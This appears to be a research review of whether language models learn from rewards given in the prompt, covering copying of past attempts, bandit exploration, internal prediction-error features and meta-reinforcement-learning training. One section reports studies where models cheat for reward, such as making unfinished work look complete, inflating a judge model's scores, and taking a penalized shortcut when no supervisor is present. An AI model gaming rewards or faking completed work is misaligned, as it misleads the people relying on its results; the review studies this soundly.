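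In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of control on ScienceWorld and two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For the Python problems, the reward is the share of tests a program passes. Qwen3.5-9B made 50 attempts at each programming problem and 10 at each ScienceWorld task, with true, flipped, random or no rewards in its record.

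The model did clearly better with true rewards than when it made independent attempts without a record. It kept most of this gain when the rewards were flipped, and it did about as well with random rewards or no rewards as with true ones. On average, it scored 2.8 percentage points higher with true rewards than with random ones on MBPP+ and 0.5 points higher on HumanEval+, but slightly lower on ScienceWorld. None of these differences was statistically significant.

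The researchers conclude that rewards have at most a small effect, but their data are too imprecise to establish this. With 40 tasks per benchmark, the 95% confidence intervals include an advantage for true rewards of up to 10 points over random rewards on MBPP+ and up to 13 points over no rewards on HumanEval+.

In these runs, the model's attempts could differ between conditions. Kwon and colleagues therefore also ran a test with a fixed record of five attempts per problem, using six models and 30 problems from each programming benchmark. They sorted the 360 pairs of model and problem into three groups:

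- In 213 pairs, the record with true rewards did not improve on independent attempts.
- In 133 pairs, it did, but flipped or random rewards worked at least as well as true ones.
- In 14 pairs, it did, and true rewards worked better than both flipped and random ones.

The figure of 14 is hard to interpret, though it looks like strong evidence against the rewards. If rewards had no effect and the scores never tied, true rewards would score highest in at least a third of the 147 improved pairs, or about 49 (own calculation). The much lower count suggests that many scores tied, for example because the model solved the problem every time in all conditions. Such a problem can't show whether the model uses its rewards. The 213 pairs without improvement don't show much either, since there was no gain to explain.

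When the record grew over time, the same sorting gave a different result on MBPP+, where true rewards performed best on half of the improved problems.

### How often the model copies its past attempts

Kwon and colleagues also measured copying directly, which gives clearer evidence. They put ten attempts at a problem in the prompt and counted how often Qwen3.5-9B wrote a program with the same structure as one of them. Some matches happen even without earlier attempts in the prompt, because the model tends to write similar programs each time.

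| Contents of the prompt | Repeats the worst attempt | Repeats the best attempt | Repeats any of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% | 16.3% |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% | 34.3% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% | 30.5% |
| Attempts with all rewards set to 0 | 2.3% | 1.7% | about 27% |
| True rewards and an instruction to try something different | 2.4% | 2.3% | about 30% |
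| True rewards, best attempt listed last | – | 13.2% | 41.9% |
| A written summary of what went wrong, without the attempts | 0.5% | 1.9% | about 12% |

Showing the attempts doubled the rate of copying. The model copied nearly as often when every attempt had a score of 0, although a player who trusted those scores would try something else. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list had a much larger effect than any change in its reward.

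The researchers also computed how much more probable an attempt $\tau$ becomes when it appears in the record $M$ for a problem $q$:

$$\Delta(\tau)=\log p(\tau\mid q,M)-\log p(\tau\mid q,M\setminus\{\tau\})$$

They averaged this over the tokens of the program. For the worst attempt without rewards, $\Delta$ was 0.416, so its tokens became about 1.5 times as probable on average. Adding a reward to the attempts changed $\Delta$ by at most 0.058, or 14% of 0.416. The claim that the reward's effect is about one seventh of the effect of showing the attempt is based on this ratio.

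The reward has a larger effect in other comparisons. The 14% figure compares a false high score with no score, whereas the difference between a false high score and the true low score is 0.114, or 27% of 0.416 (own calculation). Showing the best attempt without a reward raised the rate of copying it by 0.7 percentage points, and adding the true rewards raised the rate by another 1.2. Both changes are small, but here the reward had at least as large an effect as the exposure.

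As reinforcement learning would predict, in every case a higher score made copying more likely and a lower score made it less likely. So the rewards do affect what the model writes, but too weakly to overcome its tendency to repeat what is in the prompt.

Attempts with shuffled lines were also about as useful as intact ones. On MBPP+, the average score was 0.245 with the original attempts in the prompt, 0.243 with their lines shuffled, and 0.122 with attempts from a different problem. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the surface form matters more than the content. But a shuffled program still contains most of the right function names and formulas, so it can serve as a hint even though it doesn't run.

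### Categories with meaningless names

The reward matters much more when the model can't guess the right answer. In a task by Monea and colleagues, models sorted up to 10,000 messages into categories with names like "label5". The models could learn what these names meant only from the feedback, which was in words.

The researchers tried three ways of building the prompt. The first included every past answer with its feedback, the second only the right answers, and the third a random tenth of the right answers, redrawn for each message. The table shows accuracy at the end of the run, with the number of categories in brackets. All the models were instruction-tuned.

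| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, all answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, sampled right answers | Qwen2.5 7B, all answers | Qwen, right answers | Qwen, sampled right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 (77) | 2% | 45% | 35% | 0% | 44% | 21% |
| CLINC150 (150) | 0% | 28% | 16% | 1% | 20% | 13% |
| NLU (68) | 3% | 48% | 43% | 1% | 62% | 56% |
| TREC (6) | 9% | 79% | 84% | 13% | 53% | 89% |
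| TREC-fine (50) | 3% | 14% | 26% | 2% | 15% | 53% |

The models learned almost nothing when the prompt included every answer, but they learned a lot when it included only the right ones. Monea and colleagues report no learning when they removed the feedback. So the reward clearly drives the improvement in this task, but mostly because the researchers' code uses it to decide what goes into the prompt. Once the code has removed the wrong answers, every remaining example has the same positive feedback, and the model only has to imitate them.

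The failure when the prompt includes all the answers fits the copying that Kwon and colleagues observed. In a task with 77 categories, about 99% of the answers are wrong at the start, so a model that tends to repeat answers from its prompt will mostly repeat mistakes, even if each one is labeled "wrong".

Some of the exploration also came from outside the model. For the version with all the right answers, the researchers raised the temperature to 2, which makes the choice of category much more random. In the sampled version, the changing selection of examples added variety.

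The same paper includes a test with the original category names that is closer to the one by Kwon and colleagues. Here are the results for Llama when the prompt contained a random sample of past answers:

| Feedback in the prompt | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before any examples | 17% | 25% |
| Right and wrong answers, no feedback | 31% | 39% |
| Right and wrong answers, inverted feedback | 28% | 45% |
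| Right and wrong answers, true feedback | 46% | 58% |
| Right answers only | 66% | 81% |

Accuracy rose by about 14 points on both tasks even without feedback, though Monea and colleagues call this gain negligible. Seeing past messages and category names evidently helps. True feedback added another 15 to 19 points, so the model also learned from reading it. Removing the wrong answers added more than 20 points on top of that.

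### Do the findings conflict?

The findings conflict less than the papers' conclusions do. How informative a reward is depends on what the model already knows. Suppose feedback is wrong 10% of the time, and a model has read a program and is 95% sure the program is correct. By Bayes' rule, "failed" should lower this to 68%, and "passed" should raise it to 99%. If the model has no idea whether a meaningless label is right and starts at 50%, the same feedback should move it to 10% or 90% (own calculation). Even an ideal reasoner would therefore respond less to false feedback on a program than on a meaningless label.

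Bandits with meaningless names are the clearest case, because only the reward distinguishes the arms. In *Semantic Bandits*, Qwen3-32B played almost perfectly when the arms had random strings as names, which it could not have done without using the rewards. That bandit had only three arms and ten rounds, so the model had little to keep track of. The classification tasks had up to 150 categories and thousands of examples, and the models needed code to remove their mistakes.

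Prior knowledge doesn't explain everything, though. In the copying test, Qwen3.5-9B often repeated attempts that all had a score of 0, including the worst one. An ideal reasoner who recognized that attempt as bad would avoid it whatever its score.

The two studies that use ScienceWorld also tested models of very different ability. GPT-4.1 mini had an average best score of 88 out of 100 in the loop by Song and colleagues. Qwen3.5-9B averaged between −32 and −68 in the fixed-record tests by Kwon and colleagues. Scores can be negative because the game heavily penalizes some mistakes. A model that fails this badly may be unable to act on a reward even if it interprets it correctly. Kwon and colleagues did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters.

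The form of the feedback matters too. A separate score for each step, as in the Game of 24, shows which part of an attempt to change, which a single number for the whole attempt doesn't. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with words such as "failure" and "partial success", flipping the rewards did noticeably more harm.

More specific feedback can even override a model's knowledge of code. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models incorrect test cases as feedback on their programs. In one example, a model's program passed all 16 correct hidden tests. After receiving a failed test with a wrong expected result, the model changed the program to pass it, and the new version failed most of the hidden tests. Both open and proprietary models sometimes abandoned correct programs this way. Unlike a false score of 0, an incorrect test specifies the exact output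 to produce.

A fixed-record test on a task with an arbitrary answer would help settle the remaining disagreement. For example, the task could count a program as correct only if it follows an undocumented naming rule that the model can't guess. If true scores still helped no more than random ones, prior knowledge would not explain the result.

### Signs of the reward inside the model

Song and colleagues looked for effects of the reward in Qwen3-32B's attention heads, the parts of the network that control how much each earlier token influences the current one. For each of 100 creative writing problems, they took five of the model's texts and labelled each with a random reward of 1 or 10. Attention to a text was significantly related to its reward in 597 of 2,048 heads, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Some heads attended more to texts with high rewards and others to texts with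 low ones.

Since the rewards were random, the quality of the texts can't explain this result. But any two different labels, such as "A" and "B", might have the same effect as the rewards, and a change in attention doesn't necessarily change what the model writes.

Demircan and colleagues looked for a more specific signal, the prediction error of temporal-difference learning. In this method, a player keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, it compares the old estimate with what it now expects:

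$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count slightly less. A positive $\delta$ means things turned out better than expected. The player then adds a fraction $\alpha$ of this error to its old estimate.

In the two-step task given to Llama 3 70B, the first choice never earns anything but determines which rewards are available next, so its value comes from the rewards expected afterwards. Suppose the player values "right" at 2, goes right, and reaches a place where it expects to earn 6. With $\gamma=0.99$, the error is $0+0.99\times6-2=3.94$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the value of "right" rises from 2 to about 2.4 (own example).

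Llama's choices fitted this rule better than a version that considers only immediate rewards. A rule that repeats the most common past action fitted worse than chance, so simple copying can't explain how the model played this game.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the error signal inside the model. These small networks rewrite a layer's thousands of numbers as a combination of a few active features, which are often easier to interpret. One feature in the 34th of Llama's 80 blocks had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction error. Its activation jumped when the model received an unexpected reward or arrived somewhere unexpected.

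The researchers searched through thousands of features in every block, so a correlation like this could arise by chance. To test the feature further, they changed its value. When they set it to zero before each choice, Llama earned less and its choices fitted the learning rule less well. Forcing it to a strongly negative value weakened the later signals for values and prediction errors. Switching off the feature with the lowest correlation did not make Llama's choices fit the learning rule less well, though this is a weak control if that feature was already hardly active.

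This is the best evidence so far that a model computes something like a prediction error and uses it to choose. However, the autoencoders were specific to each task, and the study covers only one large model. It also prompted Llama to be an optimal reinforcement learning agent and get as many points as possible.

A second experiment in the same paper varied the rewards while keeping the actions fixed. Llama read records of a simple learning program moving through a 5 × 5 grid and predicted the program's next move. Its predictions were better with true rewards than with random ones. Removing the rewards made no difference while the program was still exploring but made later predictions worse. Reversing the rewards' signs had a smaller effect than removing the rewards, perhaps because the goal was still the only square with a different reward.

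In this experiment, Llama used the rewards to predict another player's choices, which doesn't require pursuing reward itself. A third experiment had no rewards. Llama read a long sequence of words produced by a random walk through a network and predicted the next word. The researchers again found features that resembled prediction errors, this time about which words would come up later. Switching off the feature that matched best lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, where 25% is the maximum possible. A prediction error inside a model is therefore a sign of learning from the prompt, but not necessarily of pursuing reward.

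### When the reward is flawed

A model that pursues the reward should keep pursuing it even when the reward no longer matches the intended task. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Honesty to Subterfuge* with tasks in which a model could get a high reward only by cheating, for example by making unfinished work look complete. After each attempt, they showed the model its reward, asked it to reflect on how to do better, and let it try again.

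GPT-4o mini never cheated on one of these tasks in 10,000 separate attempts, but it cheated in 2% of the runs with rewards and reflection. For the most capable model, the rate rose from nearly zero to as much as 97%. None of the models had special training for these tasks, so the results show that models can find unintended ways to raise a score from information in the prompt alone. But the setup combines a low reward, a record of failed attempts and a request to improve, so the results don't isolate the effect of the reward.

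The feedback can also come from another language model. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) examines essays that GPT-3.5 revises repeatedly using feedback from a judge model. It hypothesizes that the judge's scores keep rising while the quality, as rated by human experts, stays the same or falls. This can happen unintentionally if the writer model follows the judge's comments and the judge rates essays differently from human readers.

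A model's visible reward and its success at the intended goal can diverge even when the model isn't exploiting the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put models in small text-based worlds with a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. The prompts didn't explain the goal. In one world, the player is meant to circle a track and earns points for stepping on certain squares. GPT-5 mini ended up stepping back and forth between two squares, but it earned only 9 points of visible reward on average, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which circled the track as intended, earned 24.

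In another world, taking a shortcut loses points. The hidden score always includes this penalty, but the visible reward includes it only when a supervisor is present. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, which looks more like a habit of taking the shortest route than cheating behind the supervisor's back. A player who maximized the visible reward would avoid the shortcut when the supervisor was present. The models' visible rewards were higher than their hidden scores because the visible reward left out the penalty when the supervisor was absent.

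## Why would training on prediction produce exploration, and what does further training add?

Training on prediction can produce exploration because some of the text a model learns to predict comes from people and programs that explore. How much the model explores depends on whose writing the prompt resembles and on what the model infers from its own earlier choices. Further training on rewards or on examples of good play raises scores in bandit and multi-step tasks, but in bandit tasks it often does so by making models greedier.

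### A predictor as a mixture of writers

Some of the writers behind web text about repeated choices explore a lot, and others hardly at all. Let $m$ be a kind of writer, $H$ the history so far, and $\pi_m(a\mid H)$ the chance that this writer picks arm $a$ next. A perfect predictor doesn't know who is writing, so it averages over the possibilities:

$$P(a\mid H)=\sum_m P(m\mid H)\,\pi_m(a\mid H)$$

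By Bayes' rule, a writer's weight depends on how well that writer explains the past choices:

$$P(m\mid H)\propto P(m)\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi_m(a_i\mid H_{i-1})$$

The probabilities of the rewards cancel out, because an arm pays the same whoever pulls it.

Suppose there are two equally common writers. The greedy one leaves the leading arm in 5% of rounds, and the exploring one does so in 50%. At the start, the predicted chance of a switch is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 27.5%. After four rounds without a switch, the greedy writer has a probability of

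$$\frac{0.5\times0.95^4}{0.5\times0.95^4+0.5\times0.5^4}\approx0.93$$

and the predicted chance of a switch falls to 0.93 × 0.05 + 0.07 × 0.5, or about 8%. The rewards from those four rounds play no part in this, as long as the same arm stays in the lead. The model becomes less likely to explore only because it hasn't explored so far, although its choices look like those of a player who is growing confident.

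If the model samples its own choices, about 44% of its games begin with four such rounds. In other games, an early switch makes the exploring writer more likely, and the model keeps switching. Over many games, it plays like the greedy writer in about half and like the exploring writer in the rest, accurately imitating its training text.

On this account, a hint to explore works by making exploring writers more probable from the start. If the hint raises their share to 90%, the chance of a switch is initially 45.5%, then falls to 23% after four rounds without a switch and 7% after eight (own calculation). A hint at the top of the prompt could therefore lose its effect as the record of play grows.

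### Mistaking one's own choices for evidence

Imitation goes wrong when the writers knew something that the text leaves out. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices learns that the opened box always contains the prize. If the model then picks a box at random, it treats its own guess as an expert's choice and predicts a prize with certainty, though the true chance is 50%.

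The correct calculation uses only what the choice led to. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the choice and $o$ the result:

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The first line is correct when an expert chose the action, and the second when the model did. The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action that the player chose without knowing $\theta$. The second line omits $P(a\mid\theta)$ because such a choice contains no information about $\theta$.

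Ortega and colleagues apply this to a bandit with five arms. The best arm gives a reward 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert in the records picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries arm 3 and gets nothing. If it treats its own choice as an expert's, the choice multiplies the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, by six, and the missing reward divides them by only three. The probability that arm 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to about 8% (own calculation).

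In one simulated game, the model picked arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, though that arm gave only five rewards and arm 1 was the best. The model settled on a wrong arm in two of the three games shown. When it treated its choices correctly, it was mostly picking the best arm by the end of all three. The corrected rule is a form of Thompson sampling because it samples a plausible best arm based on the rewards, then acts as the expert would.

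The error matters less when the model can quickly infer from the results what the expert knew. It occurs only if the writers of the training data knew things they didn't record, so a model trained only on UCB logs would not make this error, because UCB chooses using only the recorded results.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* tests how strongly repetition alone affects a model's choices. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues wrote artificial histories for a ten-armed bandit and repeated the last choice up to 100 times. Gemma 2 2B picked the most frequent arm 96% of the time and became more certain as the repetitions increased, while Gemma 2 27B picked it 14% of the time and became less certain. The small model's behavior fits this error, but plain copying would produce the same result. The large model mostly doesn't favor the repeated arm but is still greedy, so its greediness needs another explanation.

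### Underrating one's own later choices

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar error about the future. In its example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always wins, starting with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. The best plan is to choose three diamonds.

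Suppose a model is trained on players who choose at random, then prompted to continue a game that will be won. It starts with a heart two thirds of the time, because two thirds of the winners in its data did. If it starts with a diamond, it plays the remaining two cards perfectly. It usually doesn't follow the best plan because the players it learned from usually failed to finish it.

Exploration could suffer in the same way. Trying an unfamiliar arm helps only if the player uses the result well later. If most writers in the training text didn't, a model asked for a high score would try unfamiliar arms too rarely, even if it could use the results well itself.

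Retraining the model on its own winning games corrects this. In the card game, the chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5 over three rounds of retraining (own calculation). Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to the best policy, and show improvement in small Decision Transformers. They point out that training on human preferences also uses a model's own outputs, so chat training may reduce both kinds of error.

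### Training data that contain learning

The choice of training data can make a predictor explore well. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on records of programs learning tasks instead of on text. Each record covers one task, from the program's clumsy first attempts to skilled play. The transformer only has to predict the next action, but the right prediction changes as the program improves, so the transformer must learn how past rewards lead to better actions.

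In one test, a transformer was trained on records of UCB playing ten-armed bandits. The good arms were nearly always odd-numbered in training and even-numbered in testing. The transformer still did almost as well as UCB, so it hadn't simply memorized which arms tend to be good. A second transformer, trained only on expert play, could not reliably learn new bandits, because the expert already knew the best arm and its records didn't include the search for it.

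The same approach worked in grid worlds where the player must find an invisible goal. The transformer needed a context covering two to four whole attempts to learn a nearly optimal method. It improved faster than the program it imitated, but this may be due to the training records rather than a cleverer strategy. In one test, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth attempt in the records, so imitating them meant learning in larger steps.

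Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, produced exploration without any examples of good exploration. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer reads a record of pulls and rewards, which can be random, and predicts the best arm. The training program can supply the right answer because it created the bandit. For bandits, the argument that this leads to Thompson sampling has four steps:

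1. The same record $D$ can come from many different bandits, and the best arm $a^*$ is not the same in all of them.
2. To predict as well as possible, the model must give each arm a probability equal to its share of those cases, $P(a^*=a\mid D)$.
3. In a new bandit, the model draws its next arm from these probabilities. Each arm's chance of selection then equals the probability that it is the best, as in Thompson sampling.
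4. The result goes into the record, and the probabilities become more certain as results accumulate.

The exploration comes from the model's uncertainty about the answer. In the earlier example with arms A and B at round 24, a perfect model trained on bandits with evenly spread averages would pick B as often as Thompson sampling does. If it always took its most probable answer, it would pick A every time.

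In tests on 200 new bandits with five arms, the model matched UCB and Thompson sampling. When the rewards had a hidden linear structure, it came close to LinUCB and did better than the play in its records, which came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored this structure.

The proof assumes the model has learned its training data perfectly. It also assumes that whoever made the choices in the records didn't know which arm was best. Otherwise the number of times each arm was pulled would be a clue to which was best, and the model could make the error Ortega and colleagues describe when it reads its own record. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats this method as a special case of a general framework, in which one algorithm produces the records and another supplies the answers to predict.

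Ordinary language models aren't trained on such carefully built data. People usually publish what worked and leave out their failed attempts, so much of the web probably resembles the expert records more than the full learning histories.

### Is in-context learning a policy gradient?

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) propose a different mechanism in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*. The simplest form of policy gradient, a standard way of training on rewards, is REINFORCE, which changes the weights so that outputs with above-average rewards become more likely. Kaneko and Baldwin argue that a transformer can make a similar change within a single pass over the prompt.

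They represent each past output as a list of numbers $y_i$ with a score $r_i$, and show that an attention layer can compute

$$h_{\text{out}}=h+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_i\,y_i$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal state before its next output, $N$ is the number of past outputs and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The state moves toward each past output in proportion to its score. This update equals a REINFORCE step on the internal state if the network has one simplified attention layer, the average score is subtracted from each score, and the final layer passes the state on unchanged. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them.

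Subtracting the average score makes a big difference. If two outputs scored 61 and 78, subtracting the average gives −8.5 and 8.5, so the model moves away from the worse output and toward the better one. With the raw scores, it moves toward both almost equally. The prompts in the experiments contain raw scores.

In those experiments, the models read eight of their own outputs with scores, and the researchers measured how much more probable each output became. On maths problems, the correlation between this increase and the score ranged from 0.52 for Qwen3-4B to 0.74 for Llama 3 70B. On reading comprehension, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.71. An actual REINFORCE step on the same outputs changed their probabilities in a similar direction.

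The prompts listed outputs from lowest to highest score, so a model that mostly copies the end of its prompt could produce the same correlations. When the researchers shuffled the scores, the correlations disappeared. This supports the account if the prompts contained the shuffled scores and the researchers compared the changes with the original scores. If they compared the changes with the shuffled scores, a model that follows scores should still have shown a positive correlation. Erasing the internal representation of the scores in later layers weakened the link between scores and probabilities, which is stronger support.

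This formula can't explain everything models do with scored attempts. It gives an attempt with a score of 0 no influence, yet Kwon and colleagues found that a model kept copying attempts even when every score was 0. The formula also has no term for an arm that the model has never tried, so at best it explains exploitation. All the open models in these experiments also had instruction or reasoning training, so the results can't show what prediction alone produces.

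### Training language models on bandits

Schmied and colleagues measured how greedy the Gemma 2 models were before training them. With written reasoning, the 9B and 27B models tried an average of only 6.5 of the ten arms in 50 rounds, and the 2B model tried four. Without it, all three tried about 2.5.

They also measured the knowing-doing gap by checking how often the 27B model followed its own UCB calculations. The model calculated the right arm in nearly nine out of ten cases. In those cases, it chose that arm only about 24% of the time, and about 64% of the time it chose the best of the arms it had already tried (own calculations from the reported shares). A predictor could behave this way if it learned the UCB formula from textbooks and its habits of choice from other kinds of text, though the experiment doesn't test this.

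The researchers then trained the 2B and 9B models with reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning, and regret fell for both. The share of arms that the 2B model tried rose from 40% to about 50%, and to about 70% when the training also gave a bonus for untried arms. Two simpler methods also worked well. Having the model try every arm once at the start greatly improved its later choices, and training on 32,000 games played by UCB brought the 2B model's regret close to UCB's.

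Training can lower a model's regret while making its exploration worse. *When Greedy Wins* trained Qwen 2.5 7B on a summarized history in four ways. One was to imitate UCB's written calculations. The other three used reinforcement learning with different rewards: the bandit's own reward, a less noisy score based on the chosen arm's true average, and a point for each choice that matched UCB's. The table shows results from 64 games of 300 rounds on bandits like those used in training.

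| Player | Chose the best arm | Suffix failures from round 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 71.7% | 25.0% |
| UCB | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Qwen before this training | 63.1% | 0.0% |
| Imitating UCB's calculations | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Bandit's own reward | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Score based on true averages | 81.1% | 6.2% |
| Points for matching UCB | 85.7% | 9.4% |

All four kinds of training improved average play, but each also led to some games in which the model stopped choosing the best arm. The untrained model had no such games, largely because it kept spreading its choices across the arms. Each kind of training produced only three to six of these failures, and only the highest failure rate differs from the untrained model's by more than chance would easily explain (p ≈ 0.03, own calculation).

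The model that earned points for matching UCB learned a subtly different formula, which it wrote out in 98% of its reasoning texts:

$$\bar\mu(a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n(a)+1)}{n(a)}}$$

In real UCB, the bonus of a neglected arm grows as the game goes on. The learned bonus depends only on the number of times the arm has been pulled, $n(a)$, so it stays fixed until the model pulls the arm again. With $C=0.5$, the value used for UCB in this study, an arm with four pulls has a real bonus of 0.45 at round 24 and 0.60 at round 300, while the learned bonus is 0.32 at both points (own calculation). The model can therefore permanently stop pulling an arm after a few unlucky results.

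The reward probably encouraged greedy play. Training games lasted 50 rounds, and UCB chose the arm with the highest average in 83% of the first 50 rounds. A model could therefore earn most of its points by always choosing that arm, while the rarer exploratory choices added little.

### Training across several attempts

In ordinary reinforcement learning, each attempt at a task earns credit only for its own result. A failed attempt that uncovers useful information earns nothing. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, changed this with a method called LaMer. The model gets up to three attempts at the same task and writes a reflection after each failure. An action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ earns credit for later attempts as well:

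$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{k=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma^{\,k-n}g_0^{(k)}$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward still to come within attempt $n$, and $g_0^{(k)}$ is the total reward of a later attempt $k$. With $\gamma=0.6$, a failed first attempt followed by a success worth 1 gets a credit of 0.6, if we ignore the smaller discount within attempts.

Qwen3-4B was trained to push boxes in Sokoban, find mines in MineSweeper and buy products in WebShop. The table shows how often the model succeeded on its first attempt and within three attempts.

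| Task | Before training | Best ordinary reinforcement learning | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 7% → 13% | 42% → 44% | 42% → 56% |
| MineSweeper | 5% → 9% | 52% → 55% | 44% → 74% |
| WebShop | 1% → 2% | 73% → 75% | 68% → 89% |

A model given ordinary training gained almost nothing from extra attempts, apparently because it kept doing much the same thing. LaMer succeeded somewhat less often on the first attempt in two of the tasks, but improved much more by the third attempt. It also did better on harder versions of Sokoban and MineSweeper.

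Variety alone can raise such scores, as in the loop by Song and colleagues. If all MineSweeper boards were equally hard, three independent attempts with a 44% chance each would succeed at least once in 82% of cases (own calculation), which is more than LaMer achieved. But what the model remembers seems to matter too, because in Sokoban a version trained with only its reflections reached 56%, while one trained with only the record of past attempts reached 35%. Hiding the memory from an already trained model would test this more directly.

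Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, instead reward the improvement from one attempt to the next. Without discounting, these differences add up to the result of the last attempt:

$$R_1+(R_2-R_1)+(R_3-R_2)=R_3$$

The model then has little incentive to play safe early on. In competitive games, it also trains against opponents with different habits and must infer from earlier games which kind it is facing. At tic-tac-toe against a search program, MAGE succeeded in 67% of cases, compared with 60% for LaMer and 41% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

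In WebShop, MAGE's success rate rose from 66% on the first attempt to 100% by the fifth. But this score also counts a task as solved if any attempt so far has succeeded, and five independent attempts at 66% would reach over 99% if all tasks were equally hard (own calculation). Yang and colleagues found that LaMer did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on Sokoban (69% against 72%) and WebShop (70% against 80%), whereas the LaMer paper found that it did better. The MAGE experiments let the model think at length before acting and the LaMer experiments did not, so the benefit of training across attempts may depend on such settings.

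### What trained models reveal about untrained ones

Success after further training shows that a network of that size can explore, but not that it could explore before that training. A model trained on 32,000 games played by UCB may have learned the strategy from those games, and the version of Gemini that Nie and colleagues fine-tuned on UCB's choices may have learned it the same way.

Reinforcement learning without a teacher is somewhat better evidence of an earlier ability, because it can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces sometimes. Qwen 2.5 7B improved when its reward depended on the true quality of its choices. The 3B version did not improve with that reward, but it did learn when rewarded for matching UCB. The larger model apparently started with some useful behaviour that the smaller one lacked or showed too rarely.

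Varied behaviour alone isn't enough to succeed. In the LaMer study, the untrained model produced the most varied attempts but rarely succeeded. Training made its attempts less varied and more useful.

These studies also began with models that had chat or instruction training. To separate the effects of that training from those of predicting text, researchers would have to give a pretrained model and its chat version the same bandit training and compare how quickly each improves.
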